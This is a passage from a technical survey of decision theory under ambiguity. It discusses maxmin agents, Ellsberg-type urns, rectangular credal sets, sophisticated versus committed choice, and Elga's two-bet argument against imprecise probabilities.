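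That description is slightly unfair. A maxmin agent that gives up 0.3 for nothing does not change its bet, because the loss lowers the value of every option equally. The agent changes its bet because of the hedge on green that it got for the 0.3. But the hedge is worthless once the agent knows the ball is not green, so one can still object that the agent violates consequentialism.

Marciano Siniscalchi defends sophistication. In the approach he set out in 2006, the agent works backwards from its later choices and treats them as constraints on its present ones. Such an agent never buys the losing option. It also has good reason to refuse the report, because it correctly predicts that it would use the information to make a choice it now considers worse. People avoid information or limit their own options for similar reasons when they expect temptation.

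Al-Najjar and Weinstein reject the comparison of the agent with the urn to a smoker who throws away her cigarettes or a player who commits to a move. The smoker is dealing with an urge she cannot reason away, and the player influences an opponent. But the agent is protecting itself against its own way of handling uncertainty, which it could change on reflection.

This reply is stronger against the agent's decision rule than against its beliefs. If the credal set is a matter of taste, the agent can replace it with a single distribution. If the set comes from evidence, reflection will not narrow it, but the agent can still reconsider whether to apply maxmin afresh after every observation. Al-Najjar and Weinstein themselves grant in *Rejoinder* (2009) that the Bayesian method does not explain what makes beliefs reasonable or how an agent should form them.

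The charge also applies only to theories that keep a complete ranking of acts and weaken the sure-thing principle to allow for a dislike of ambiguity. Al-Najjar and Weinstein set aside Bewley's incomplete preferences and minimax regret.

### Which news the agent expects

Hill (2020), in *Dynamic consistency and ambiguity*, questions the assumption that the agent in the urn argument expects to hear either "green" or "not green". The whole dispute depends on this assumption, because dynamic consistency applies to plans for the news an agent expects. Suppose the agent thinks it might also hear nothing. It will prefer blue-or-green after silence and red-or-green after "not green". Since these later preferences disagree, dynamic consistency puts no constraint on how the agent ranks the two acts beforehand.

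Hill proves that whenever an agent expects at least two possible messages, some ambiguity-averse preferences satisfy this version of dynamic consistency. His example is an investor in a drug company whose problem has the same structure as the urn. In urn terms, the agent has no idea how the 60 balls divide between blue and green. It expects to hear nothing with probability 2/3, "green" with a probability between 1/12 and 1/6, and "not green" otherwise.

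The agent forms its initial credal set by combining these probabilities with the beliefs it expects to have after each message. Red is then worth 5/18 and blue 0, while blue-or-green is worth 19/36 and red-or-green 7/18, which matches Ellsberg's preferences. But the example achieves this consistency by discarding the one thing the agent knew about the urn, that the probability of red is exactly 1/3. The credal set now lets that probability range from 5/18 to 17/36.

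An experimenter could also announce that the report will say only "green" or "not green". Hill shows that a dynamically consistent agent that believes this cannot have the urn preferences. He concludes that an agent with those preferences must be expecting something else, so its choices on this tree cannot show that it is inconsistent. That answers the accusation, but it doesn't help an agent that knows it will hear one of these two reports, knows only the limits on the number of blue balls, and still has to decide how to bet.

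Hill's treatment of free information relies on the same link between present and expected beliefs. By agreeing to hear a report, an agent learns something about what it will later believe, so Hill allows its beliefs to change as soon as it agrees. He compares this to insurance, where the probability of damage may depend on whether the owner has bought a policy. A dynamically consistent maxmin agent then assigns a report non-negative value, whatever options it will have later, if and only if its credal set after accepting the report is contained in its credal set after declining it.

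For example, suppose the agent already expects to be told whether the ball is red, and someone offers to tell it whether the ball is green. If the agent will get both reports, its credal set narrows and it accepts the offer. If the report on green replaces the one on red, its credal set may widen. With Hill's numbers, the probability of red goes from exactly 1/3 to a range from 2/15 to 4/5. An agent that will have to choose between bets on red and blue then values its position at 2/15 if it accepts and at 1/3 if it declines. It refuses the offer because accepting would mean losing the report on red.

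The comparison with insurance is the weak point, because a policy can make an owner careless and so change the chance of a fire, but agreeing to hear about a ball does not change its colour or the contents of the urn. If the agent's probability for red changes only because the agent has agreed to listen, it has preserved dynamic consistency by changing the beliefs that caused the conflict.

### Two games against a bookie

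Grünwald and Halpern (2011), in *Making Decisions Using Sets of Probabilities*, explain the reversal by modelling a maxmin agent as playing against a bookie, who picks a distribution from the credal set and gains whatever the agent loses. In an early game, the bookie must pick before anyone makes the observation. In a late game, the bookie picks after both sides have seen it. Each game has an equilibrium, a pair of strategies in which neither side can gain by changing only its own. The agent's equilibrium strategy in the early game is the plan that is best under its original credal set, while in the late game it is the choice that is best under the updated set.

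In the urn example, the early bookie chooses the number of blue balls before the draw. If an agent wins on green and plans to bet on blue after hearing "not green", it has a 2/3 chance of winning whatever number the bookie chooses. The late bookie chooses the number after hearing "not green". It chooses 15 blue balls if the agent bets on blue and 45 if the agent bets on red.

Grünwald and Halpern let the agent randomise, which reduces the loss from the reversal but doesn't prevent it. After "not green", tossing a fair coin to choose between red and blue wins with probability 1/2 whatever the urn's composition, which is better than the 2/5 the agent can guarantee by betting on red. Beforehand, however, a plan to toss the coin guarantees only a 7/12 chance of winning, against 2/3 for the blue plan. The agent still wants to change its plan after the update, and the change lowers the chance guaranteed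 beforehand by 1/12 instead of 1/6.

On their account there is no real inconsistency, because the agent answers a different question in each evaluation. An agent in the early game should keep its original plan after the observation, and an agent in the late game should plan from the start to make the later choice. They also explain that free information can hurt the agent in the late game because the bookie receives it too and may make better use of it.

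In the urn example, only the observation "not green" overturns the plan, but Grünwald and Halpern describe a case in which every observation does. An agent must predict whether Y is 0 or 1, and knows that Y is 1 with probability 2/3. It will first see a signal, but knows nothing about how the signal relates to Y. Its best plan is to ignore the signal and predict 1, which is right with probability 2/3. After either signal, prior-by-prior updating dilates the probability that Y is 1 from 2/3 to the interval [0, 1], and the agent tosses a coin to choose its prediction. Grünwald and Halpern prove that ignoring the observation is an optimal plan whenever, for each distribution of Y that the agent considers possible, its credal set contains a joint distribution with that marginal under which Y is independent of the observation.

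Updating can reduce accuracy far more when the signal is informative. In another of their examples, with a parameter set to 0.01, the agent considers two distributions. The signal is 0 with probability 0.99 under the first and 1 with probability 0.99 under the second. Under each distribution, Y is 1 with probability 0.99 after the more likely signal and 0.01 after the less likely one. Always predicting 1 is therefore right about 98 per cent of the time under both. But if the agent sees the signal 0 and updates prior by prior, the probability that Y is 1 becomes 0.99 under the first distribution and 0.01 under the second, so the agent again does no better than a coin toss. This method ignores that the signal was 99 times as likely under the first distribution. Ignoring this would be right in the late game, where the bookie chooses the distribution after the signal appears.

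An ordinary urn is closer to the early game, because nobody refills it after the report. That is a reason to keep to the blue plan, but an agent that does so must accept that its bet after "not green" depends on what green would have paid. It bets on blue if green pays 1 and on red if green pays 0.

Against a real bookie, it is sensible for the choice between red and blue to depend on what green pays. A bookie who has to pay out on green wants few green balls in the urn, so in equilibrium the urn holds at least 30 blue balls, and blue is at least as good a bet as red. If green pays nothing, the bookie keeps blue balls scarce, and the urn holds at most 30 of them. The payoff on green is thus evidence about the contents of the urn. If no one filled the urn with the agent's bets in mind, the payoff is no longer evidence about its contents, and the objection from consequentialism applies again.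 The only argument left for betting on blue is that it completes a plan with a guaranteed 2/3 chance of winning, but at least half of that chance may have come from the green balls, which the report has just excluded.

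## Choosing a set that keeps plans stable

Changing a maxmin agent's credal set can stop it from abandoning the blue plan, even if it keeps the maxmin rule and prior-by-prior updating. If the set has the right shape, the agent's first evaluation already accounts for the evaluations it will make after each report, so no report gives it a reason to change its plan.

### Rectangular sets

Suppose an agent will learn whether an event E has occurred. Any distribution p then splits into a probability for E and two conditional distributions:

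p(A) = p(E) p(A | E) + p(not-E) p(A | not-E).

An agent's one-step-ahead beliefs are its probabilities for what it may learn next. A credal set is rectangular if combining p(E) from one member, the distribution given E from a second and the distribution given not-E from a third always gives a member of the set.

The urn's credal set fails this test when the first report is "green" or "not green". With 45 blue balls, "not green" has probability 5/6. With 15 blue balls, red has probability 2/3 given "not green". Multiplying these gives red a probability of 5/9, but every member of the set gives it 1/3.

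With more stages, the same condition applies at every point of the tree. Let C_t be the agent's updated set at some point reached at time t, and let M_t be the one-step-ahead beliefs that C_t contains. The original set is rectangular if, at every such point,

C_t = { Σ m(E) p_E : m in M_t, and p_E in the updated set after E, for each E },

where the sum runs over the events the agent may learn next. Every set satisfies half of this equation, because each of its members is a combination of its own parts. The other half requires the set to be large enough to contain all the mixed combinations.

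Epstein and Schneider show that one can also start from the one-step-ahead beliefs. Choosing a closed, convex set of one-step-ahead probabilities for each point of the tree determines exactly one rectangular set, which contains every distribution whose one-step-ahead probabilities lie within the chosen sets at every point. For example, a modeller might assume that a quantity rises or falls by 1 each period, and that the probability of a rise is always between 0.4 and 0.6.

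If a set is rectangular, updating prior by prior and updating by maximum likelihood give the same set of conditional distributions. Every admissible conditional distribution is paired with every admissible probability of the observed event, so keeping only the members that gave the event its highest probability eliminates no conditional distribution. For the same reason, the observation provides no evidence about which conditional distribution to trust. In the original urn, "not green" is evidence for compositions with many blue balls, but a rectangular set cannot represent that. The modeller can still let the one-step-ahead sets depend on past observations, but must then specify how.

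### Working backwards

Rectangularity allows the agent to find an act's lowest expected value one stage at a time. If m gives the probabilities of the next report and p_E is the distribution after report E, the expected value of an act f is

Σ m(E) E_{p_E}(f).

Whatever m is, this sum is smallest when each conditional expectation is smallest, because the weights m(E) are never negative. A rectangular set contains the distribution that combines m with all of these worst conditionals. The agent can therefore calculate V_E(f), the lowest expected value after each report, and then choose the worst m:

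V(f) = min Σ m(E) V_E(f), over all one-step-ahead beliefs m.

With many stages, the agent starts at the last one and works backwards. If the act also pays u_t at time t, and the agent multiplies payoffs by β for each period of delay, the recursion is

V_t(f) = u_t + β min Σ m(E) V_{t+1}(f after E), over all m in M_t.

Dynamic consistency follows because later payoffs enter the formula only through their values after each report, and raising any of those values can't lower the total. So if one plan is at least as good as another after every report, it is at least as good now.

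Without rectangularity, the recursion can give too low a value, because the worst cases at different stages may belong to different distributions. For the bet on red-or-green, the worst case at both stages is an urn with 45 blue balls, and the recursion correctly gives 1/2. For blue-or-green, the worst case after "not green" is an urn with 15 blue balls, but the worst case at the first stage is an urn with 45, which makes "not green" most likely. The recursion combines these two urns and gives 5/6 × 1/3 + 1/6 × 1 = 4/9, although the bet wins with probability 2/3 under every distribution in the original set.

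### Epstein and Schneider's theorem

Rectangularity is also necessary for dynamic consistency. Epstein and Schneider consider an agent that has maxmin preferences at every point of a fixed tree, ignores branches it can no longer reach, gives every event in the tree positive probability, and ranks lotteries with known probabilities the same way throughout. They prove that the agent is dynamically consistent on the tree if and only if its credal set is rectangular and it updates prior by prior.

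The proof that consistency requires rectangularity goes roughly as follows.

1. By dynamic consistency, the later part of an act affects its present value only through its values after each possible report, and the present value rises with them.
2. The maxmin axioms imply that the agent combines these later values by taking a lowest expected value over some set of probabilities for the next report.
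3. Acts whose payoffs depend only on the next report show that this set consists of the agent's own one-step-ahead beliefs.
4. The agent therefore evaluates every act by its lowest expected value over all combinations of its one-step-ahead beliefs with its later conditional distributions. Only one closed, convex set can represent given maxmin preferences, so the agent's set must already contain all of these combinations.

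This parallels the standard result that an expected-utility agent with a single distribution is dynamically consistent if and only if it uses Bayes' rule. A maxmin agent must also meet a condition on its initial beliefs.

### Enlarging the urn's set

An agent whose set is not rectangular can replace it with its rectangular hull, the smallest rectangular set that contains it. In the urn, the probability q of "not green" ranges from 1/2 to 5/6, and the probability r of red given "not green" ranges from 2/5 to 2/3. The hull contains all combinations:

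(p(red), p(blue), p(green)) = (qr, q(1 − r), 1 − q).

The original line segment becomes a four-sided region. Its corners correspond to these urns of 90 balls:

| q | r | Red | Blue | Green | In the original set? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 2/3 | 30 | 15 | 45 | Yes |
| 5/6 | 2/5 | 30 | 45 | 15 | Yes |
| 1/2 | 2/5 | 18 | 27 | 45 | No |
| 5/6 | 2/3 | 50 | 25 | 15 | No |

The two new corners lower the values of red and of blue-or-green, the two bets whose probabilities the agent knew.

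| Bet | Value with the original set | Value with the hull |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 1/3 | 1/5 |
| Blue | 1/6 | 1/6 |
| Red or green | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Blue or green | 2/3 | 4/9 |

The agent is now consistent, because it prefers red-or-green both at the start and after the report "not green". Its choice after the report is unchanged, since the hull and the original set give the same updated beliefs. It became consistent by reversing its original preference, so it no longer wants to commit beforehand to the blue plan, which it would still prefer if it used the original set.

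Epstein and Schneider find the original preference intuitive and don't offer the hull as a solution to this example. They conclude that dynamic consistency can be problematic under ambiguity, and they attribute this to choices that one-step-ahead beliefs cannot express. In this example, the agent knows the exact combined probability of blue and green, but not the probability of green or the probability of blue given "not green".

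### Whether the larger set represents belief

The agent knows the urn has 30 red balls, but the hull includes the probabilities for an urn with 50, so it can't be a set of beliefs about the urn. Epstein and Schneider distinguish the probability laws an agent thinks possible from the set it uses to make choices. The set used for choice reflects both the agent's information and its reasoning, in particular its decision to work backwards.

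They illustrate this with an agent that considers every distribution over whole histories within a certain Kullback–Leibler divergence of a reference model. This set is not rectangular, but the agent can build the rectangular set from the one-step-ahead beliefs that the original set implies, and use it to make decisions. They know of no intuitive choice that this replacement rules out, though they admit they cannot prove there is none.

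The distinction explains why the larger set may contain distributions the agent rules out, but the resulting choices can still be harmful. With the hull, the agent would exchange the bet on blue-or-green for a sure 0.5, although every distribution it thinks possible gives the bet an expected value of 2/3. Maxmin still guarantees an expected payoff with the larger set, but the agent can reject an option it knows has a higher one.

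One less troubling case, from Epstein and Schneider's *IID* (2003), is a series of unrelated coins about which the agent has the same limited information. Suppose each coin has a probability of heads between 1/3 and 2/3. One natural credal set contains the distributions under which the tosses are independent, together with their mixtures. The rectangular set also contains distributions under which the second coin lands heads with probability 2/3 if the first lands heads and 1/3 if it lands tails. A bet that the first two tosses will differ is worth 4/9 with the first set and 1/3 with the second.

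Epstein and Schneider argue that one should judge a set only by the choices it produces, even if the extra distributions look odd for unrelated coins. With the rectangular set, the agent's preferences about later tosses never depend on earlier results, which is a reasonable way to define independence. They also prove a law of large numbers under which the agent is certain that the long-run share of heads will stay between 1/3 and 2/3, but not that it will settle on one value. That suits an agent that does not know how the coins differ. The urn is a harder case because the agent knows the number of red balls, which links the two stages, and the hull discards this information.

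### An axiomatic case for the hull

Ceron and Vergopoulos defend the enlargement for an agent with a unanimity ranking based on its evidence and another ranking that governs its choices. They use an urn of 100 balls with as many red balls as yellow and as many blue as pink. The agent will first learn whether the drawn ball is in {red, blue} or {yellow, pink}. A bet on blue or yellow has an expected value of 1/2 under every admissible distribution. But whichever group the agent learns the ball is in, the bet's probability of winning could then be anything from 0 to 1, so a maxmin agent values it at 0.

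Two main axioms determine how the agent should choose before the report.

- *Consistency* requires the agent to follow the unanimity ranking between acts whose uncertainty the next report resolves, and to carry such rankings back from later reports to its present choice. It doesn't require the agent to follow the ranking between other acts.
- *Caution* concerns an act g whose payoff the next report settles. If the evidence does not establish, after any possible report, that another act f is better than g, the agent must now like g at least as much as f.

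The axioms and some standard conditions hold if and only if the agent applies maxmin to the rectangular hull of the evidence. Consistency keeps the agent's set within the hull, and caution makes the agent use all of it. *Dynamically consistent preferences under imprecise probabilistic information* (Riedel, Tallon and Vergopoulos, 2018) uses weaker axioms, under which the agent's set must be rectangular and lie within the hull but need not be the whole hull.

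In the four-colour urn, caution requires the agent to prefer any sure positive payment to the bet on blue-or-yellow, because after either report the bet could, given the evidence, be worth less than the payment. The agent would therefore accept a sure 0.01 in place of a bet that it knows has a 1/2 chance of paying 1. Ceron and Vergopoulos blame the evidence-based ranking, which treats the bet as unambiguous although it becomes highly ambiguous after either report. This argument persuades only someone who already accepts that the later evaluations should govern the present one. Ceron and Vergopoulos show that if the agent instead follows the unanimity ranking between all acts, it keeps the original set and updates prior by prior, and in general loses dynamic consistency.

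For the three-colour urn, a rectangular set that stays within the evidence can contain only one distribution. If two members of the original set differ in the number of blue balls, recombining their parts changes the probability of red, which the evidence fixes. The agent can therefore satisfy rectangularity and avoid the conflict only by treating one composition as certain or by including compositions it knows to be false.

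### When the order of the reports changes

Suppose the agent first learns whether the ball is red. Under the original set, red has probability exactly 1/3, and the probability of blue given "not red" ranges from 1/4 to 3/4. The set already contains every combination of these probabilities, so it is rectangular. The agent can prefer blue-or-green beforehand and keep that preference.

The hull that removed the reversal for the other order does not keep plans stable here. It allows red a probability of 5/9 and blue a probability of 3/4 given "not red", but combining the two leaves green only 1/9, which is below the hull's minimum of 1/6. Suppose an agent using the hull will receive 1 if the ball is red, and otherwise must choose between a sure 0.3 and a bet on blue. Beforehand, the plan to bet on blue is worth 1/2 and the plan to take the 0.3 is worth only 0.44, so the agent plans to bet. After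 learning "not red", the agent values the bet at only 1/4 and takes the 0.3 instead.

No larger set solves both problems if every distribution in it gives all three colours positive probability. If the agent learns about green first, either the probability of green or the ratio of red to blue is constant along each side of a rectangular set. If it learns about red first, either the probability of red or the ratio of blue to green is constant. Each side of a set that is rectangular for both orders would have to fix one quantity from each pair, which determines the whole distribution, so the set can contain only one distribution.

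The agent could use a different hull for each order, but then the value it gives a bet would depend on the reports it expects. If it expects no report, the original set is rectangular and the bet on blue-or-green is worth 2/3. If it will hear whether the ball is green, its best plan is worth 1/2 under the corresponding hull. An agent that compared these values would again pay to avoid the report.

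Ceron and Vergopoulos quote Al-Najjar and Weinstein's complaint that a sensible theory of updating should not be limited to the situations where it works. Rectangular sets are most useful when the order of observations is fixed, as in many economic models, so the complaint is more serious for an agent that can choose what to observe first.

### Choquet expected utility and the smooth model

CEU leaves less room for ambiguity. Dominiak and Lefort (2009), in *Unambiguous Events and Dynamic Choquet Preferences*, consider a CEU agent that satisfies consequentialism on a fixed tree. They prove that it is dynamically consistent if and only if the last stage of information consists of unambiguous events and the agent updates by the naive Bayes rule. An event E is unambiguous in this sense if, for every event A,

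v(A) = v(A and E) + v(A and not-E).

Its decision weight is then the same wherever its payoffs rank. For such events, the naive Bayes, Dempster–Shafer and prior-by-prior formulas agree.

The urn's capacity meets the condition if the agent first learns whether the ball is red, but not if it first learns whether the ball is green. A maxmin agent can fix the second case by adopting the hull, which leaves the probability of green ambiguous. A CEU agent cannot adopt the hull, because the hull is not the core of a capacity. For example, an urn with 18 red, 45 blue and 27 green balls satisfies the hull's bounds on events but lies outside the hull, because its probability of red given "not green" is 2/7, below the hull's minimum of 2/5.

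Eichberger, Grant and Kelsey had already shown that, for a convex capacity, E is unambiguous whenever v(E) and v(not-E) sum to 1. This is not true in general. In the four-colour urn, the agent knows that each group has probability 1/2. But blue-or-yellow has lower probability 1/2, while blue and yellow each have lower probability 0, so neither group is unambiguous. Dominiak and Lefort make the same point with a similar urn of Zhang's.

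The reversal also occurs in the smooth model. Savochkin and colleagues give an example in which the agent considers every division of the 60 balls equally likely, φ(x) = ln(1 + x), and bets pay 100. Before the report, the agent values the bet on blue-or-green the same as a sure 66.7 and the bet on red-or-green the same as a sure 63.8. If it updates each distribution after the report "not green" but leaves their weights unchanged, these values become about 39 and 52. If it also updates the weights by Bayes' rule, the values are closer, at about 46 and 48, but their order still reverses.

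Savochkin and colleagues characterise when a smooth agent can avoid such reversals. They assume that there are two possible reports, each leaving at least two states possible, and that φ is smooth and bends downwards. Apart from a technical condition, dynamic consistency and consequentialism can then hold together only in three cases:

- the agent has no ambiguity about which report it will hear;
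- the agent has no ambiguity about what remains uncertain after each report;
- φ is exponential, φ(z) = c − k e^(−γz) with positive k and γ, and the ranking of acts that differ only within one reported event does not depend on that event's probability.

The exponential works because it turns sums into products. If E has probability a, and the act's conditional expected values are x given E and y given not-E, then

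e^(−γ[ax + (1 − a)y]) = e^(−γax) × e^(−γ(1 − a)y).

For a fixed a, payoffs outside E contribute only a common factor, which does not affect how the agent ranks acts that differ within E. The extra condition is needed because the agent may be uncertain about a.

One can still make the smooth model consistent by applying it separately at each stage, as Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji did in 2009, but the resulting preferences over whole plans usually no longer fit the original smooth formula. Maxmin is easier to work with because applying it stage by stage always gives the same values as applying it once to a rectangular set.

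## Planning around one's own later choices

A maxmin agent that keeps its original credal set for the urn prefers the blue plan beforehand but prefers to bet on red after the report "not green". How much the agent loses from this change depends on whether it foresees the change and can prevent it. Suppose the agent wins 1 if the ball is green and must otherwise bet on red or blue. Before the report, someone offers to replace this arrangement with a sure 0.6.

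A naive agent expects to carry out whichever plan looks best now. A sophisticated agent predicts its later choice correctly and plans around it. A committed agent can bind itself beforehand, for example by leaving instructions with someone who will place the bet.

| Agent | Bet it expects to make after "not green" | Value of keeping the choice | Response to the sure 0.6 | Value beforehand of what it ends up with |
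|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | Blue | 2/3 | Refuses | 1/2 |
| Sophisticated | Red | 1/2 | Accepts | 0.6 |
| Committed | Blue | 2/3 | Refuses | 2/3 |

The naive agent ends up worst off because it turns down 0.6 and then bets on red. The sophisticated agent avoids this mistake but accepts 0.6 instead of a plan it values at 2/3.

### Preferences between decision trees

Robert Strotz described sophisticated choice in the 1950s, for people whose tastes change over time. His rule, consistent planning, is to choose the best plan that one will carry out. The agent first works out what it will do at its last decision, discards every plan that requires anything else, and then does the same for the decision before it.

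Economists usually interpret this as a game between an agent's successive selves. Siniscalchi (2011), in *Dynamic choice under ambiguity*, objects that this interpretation doesn't explain what it means for a single agent to plan consistently. His own account uses only the agent's initial preferences, but these cover decision trees, which specify the options available at every point, as well as acts.

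Three decision trees for the urn differ in the bets they allow after the agent learns "not green": only blue, only red, or either colour. A maxmin agent prefers the blue-only tree to the red-only tree. If it is also indifferent between the red-only tree and the tree that allows either colour, it places no value on having blue available later, although it would like to commit to blue in advance. Siniscalchi concludes that such an agent must expect to choose red when both bets are available.

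An observer can measure later preferences in a similar way. Suppose that after the report "not green", the agent will choose between a bet on red and a sure payment y. If y is above 2/5, a sophisticated agent is indifferent beforehand between having this choice and having only the payment. If y is below 2/5, it is indifferent between having the choice and having only the bet. The switching point, 2/5, is therefore the value the agent will place on the bet after the report.

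Siniscalchi's main theorem concerns agents with complete and transitive preferences between plans. It states that such an agent values every tree exactly as much as the plan consistent planning selects from it if and only if its preferences between trees are also complete and transitive and meet three conditions:

- *Sophistication.* Removing later options that the agent will strictly reject does not change the value of the tree now.
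- *Weak commitment.* If the agent will be indifferent between its later options, the tree is worth as much as one in which it chooses between them a step earlier.
- *Strategic rationality.* Removing options that the agent rejects now does not change the value of the tree.

The version for maxmin and prior-by-prior updating adds a further condition. Suppose the agent prefers a plan to a sure payment after a report, and the plan pays at least as much as that payment in every state the report excludes. Then the agent must also prefer the plan to the payment before the report.

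The condition on ties has a large effect. Suppose the urn may hold anything from 15 to 60 blue balls, instead of 15 to 45. After "not green", bets on red and blue are both worth 1/3. Beforehand, the blue plan is worth 2/3 and the red plan 1/3. Consistent planning breaks the tie in favour of the earlier preference, so the agent values the open choice at 2/3. But if the upper limit is 59 blue balls, red is slightly better after the report, and the open choice is worth 31/90 (about 0.34), just over half as much.

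Extending the sophistication condition to ties would not solve this problem. Siniscalchi proves that, under mild assumptions, the stronger condition forces the agent to obey the sure-thing principle for the events in the tree, which rules out the urn preferences.

### What the sophisticated agent gives up

An obvious objection to sophistication is that the agent knowingly gives up value. Nothing outside the agent prevents it from betting on blue after learning "not green". It accepts 0.6 only because it predicts that it will refuse that bet.

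The loss can be much larger, as one of Siniscalchi's examples shows. An agent wins 1 if it correctly guesses whether Y is 0 or 1, and it can first see a signal that is also 0 or 1. It considers two distributions and their mixtures. Under one, the signal and Y are both 1 with probability 0.98, and under the other, they are both 0 with probability 0.98. Under both, each of the two ways the signal and Y can differ has probability 0.01.

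Following the signal wins with probability 0.98 under every distribution in the set. But an agent that updates prior by prior guesses 0 after seeing the signal 1. Under the distribution that favours 0, this signal occurs only as an error, so a guess of 1 is certain to lose, whereas a guess of 0 wins with probability at least 1/99 under every distribution. By the same reasoning, the agent guesses 1 after the signal 0. It therefore always guesses against the signal and wins with probability 0.02.

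Without the signal, the lower probability of winning is 0.01 for either guess. The signal is therefore worth 0.97 to an agent that can commit, but only 0.01 to a sophisticated agent that cannot. If the agent can toss a coin to choose its guess, it wins with probability 1/2 whether or not it sees the signal, so the signal is worthless.

Siniscalchi describes this as a trade-off between information and commitment. An agent that doesn't see the signal has to make the same guess whatever the signal is. An agent that sees it can vary its guess, but can no longer be sure that it will stick to one. Information therefore need not help a sophisticated agent.

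This explains the agent's behaviour but doesn't answer the objection. Siniscalchi does draw a practical recommendation from his account. If someone can irrevocably remove the bet on red before the report, the sophisticated agent wants it removed, even though it will be unhappy about this after hearing "not green". He argues that the agent should follow its initial preferences, because there are no separate selves with conflicting interests. But this gives priority to the evaluation the agent makes when it knows less.

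### Statistical rules after the data

Statisticians face the same problem when they choose a decision rule before seeing the data. Lim and Park call a criterion dynamically consistent if every rule it selects beforehand prescribes, for almost all data, an action that is still optimal by the criterion the statistician uses afterwards. A minimax rule has the best worst case over all possible states, but there is no obvious criterion to pair with it after the data are seen. Updating the set of all priors would not supply one, because it usually leaves the set unchanged.

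Lim and Park find a suitable criterion in the game against nature. If the game has an equilibrium, nature's choice in it is called a least favourable prior, and the minimax rule maximises expected payoff under that prior. If, after some data, the rule prescribed an action that was not best for a Bayesian who had updated this prior, changing that action would raise the rule's expected payoff under the prior. This is impossible because the rule already maximises that payoff. So a minimax agent acts as a Bayesian with the least favourable prior would, for almost all data under that prior.

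The same holds for minimax regret, because the best attainable payoff in each state does not depend on the rule the agent picks. But a least favourable prior depends on the payoffs and the available rules, so it need not describe what anyone believes. To test whether people would want to follow the rule after seeing the data, Lim and Park check whether the updated prior is at all plausible.

In an example from Jörg Stoye, a fair coin assigns each of 1,100 patients to treatment X or treatment Y. Of the 1,000 patients who receive X, 550 recover. Of the 100 who receive Y, 99 recover. The minimax-regret rule in effect counts each recovery under Y and each failure under X as a vote for Y, and every other result as a vote for X. Y gets 99 + 450 = 549 votes and X gets 551, so the rule prescribes X.

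The estimated difference between the recovery rates is 0.44, with a standard error below 0.02. Yet every least favourable prior gives probability 1 to states in which the rates differ by about 0.023, so a Bayesian with such a prior cannot learn from any data that the difference is larger.

A fair coin would almost never divide the patients so unevenly, and with groups of equal size the rule picks the treatment with the higher recovery rate. Lim and Park find milder cases in data from an experiment in Saudi Arabia, in which researchers told some men how many other men support women working outside the home. In one subgroup, 7 of the 30 men who received this information signed their wives up for a job-matching service, compared with 1 of the 16 who did not. The rule recommends withholding the information, although providing it did significantly better in a one-sided test at the 5 per cent level.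 But the evidence is fairly weak, since the subgroups overlap and only 2 of the 18 such conflicts that Lim and Park list reach that level.

Their alternative uses a single distribution μ over the data z and a set Q_z of distributions over the states for each possible z. The value of a decision rule δ is

V(δ) = Σ μ(z) min E_p[u(δ(z))], with the minimum over all p in Q_z,

where u(δ(z)) is the payoff of the action the rule prescribes for z. A second criterion replaces the lowest expected payoff with the largest expected regret. Q_z need not come from updating a prior, and could be a confidence region. If every decision rule is available, the agent can optimise separately for each z, so μ doesn't affect what it does after the data.

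Lim and Park show that an agent uses the first criterion if and only if its preferences satisfy three axioms. The axioms require it to follow expected utility for acts whose payoffs depend only on the data, to rank its actions for one set of data independently of its actions for the others, and to follow maxmin once it has the data.

For the urn, the criterion requires a single probability for the report. Suppose the agent gives "not green" a probability of 2/3, and afterwards allows the same range of probabilities for red as under prior-by-prior updating. Blue-or-green is then worth 1/3 + 2/3 × 1/3 = 5/9, and red-or-green is worth 1/3 + 2/3 × 2/5 = 3/5. The agent prefers the red plan throughout, so it has no wish to commit to blue. By contrast, Siniscalchi's agent still evaluates plans with its original set, so it foresees making a choice that it now considers second best.

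Lim and Park's criterion thus achieves consistency as a rectangular set does, with a single distribution for the first stage, and it has the same drawback. The agent values blue-or-green at 5/9 although it knows that the bet wins with probability 2/3. It must also assign exact probabilities to its own observations. Lim and Park argue that a researcher may know from experience what results a study is likely to give, even without assigning probabilities to the underlying parameters. That is plausible in a field with many similar studies, but much less so for an agent in an unfamiliar environment.

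### Elga's two bets

In all these examples, the agent changes its mind because it learns something. Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, argues that a set of probabilities causes trouble even when the agent learns nothing. Someone offers an agent two bets on a proposition H, one immediately after the other. Bet A loses 10 if H is true and wins 15 if it is false, while bet B wins 15 if H is true and loses 10 if it is false. The agent knows beforehand that it will receive both offers. Its probabilities for H range from 0.1 to 0.8 and do not change between the offers.

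| Bets accepted | Payoff if H | Payoff if not H | Range of expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| A only | −10 | 15 | −5 to 12.5 |
| B only | 15 | −10 | −7.5 to 10 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Accepting both bets guarantees a gain of 5, so Elga claims that a perfectly rational agent will accept at least one. An agent with a single probability for H always does, because A has positive expected value if that probability is below 0.6 and B does if it is above 0.4. But a maxmin agent that judges each bet alone refuses both, because A's lower expectation is −5 and B's is −7.5.

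An agent can avoid refusing both bets by evaluating them at the midpoint of the probability interval, here 0.45. Elga replies that it is odd for evidence to fix an exact price for every bet when it is too thin to fix an exact probability.

Maxmin needs no such repair if the agent reasons backwards. If it has accepted A, then accepting B gives it a sure 5, while refusing B leaves it with A alone, worth −5, so it accepts B. If it has refused A, it will also refuse B and end up with 0. Accepting A therefore leads to 5 rather than 0, so the agent accepts both bets.

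In *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp* (2012), Elga concedes that his argument fails against maxmin for this reason, and credits Teddy Seidenfeld, Nils-Eric Sahlin and Paul Weirich with pointing it out. He adds that a maxmin agent may still pay to avoid relevant information, as it does in the urn example.

Backward reasoning succeeds here because the agent's preferences do not change between the two offers. The value of B depends on whether the agent holds A. This is compatible with consequentialism because A can still affect what the agent receives, whereas the payoff on green cannot once the agent has learned "not green".

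### When the agent cannot rank its options

Elga's argument is stronger against agents that leave some options unranked. Suppose an agent may choose anything that is best under at least one distribution in its set, as E-admissibility allows. If it has refused A, it may also refuse B, because B has a negative expected payoff when H has probability 0.1. If it has accepted A, it may accept or refuse B, because A alone is better than both bets when the probability of H is below 0.4. The agent therefore can't work out by backward reasoning whether it would accept B after accepting A. It can refuse A and then B without breaking its rule at either step, although it can see from the start that accepting both would be better than refusing both.

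According to Elga, Isaac Levi accepted this consequence. Levi thought that when several distributions are permissible, an agent need not use the same one for two separate decisions, and that requiring it to do so would make probability judgements too rigid. This defends each refusal by itself, but the agent still ends up with 0 when it could have had a sure 5.

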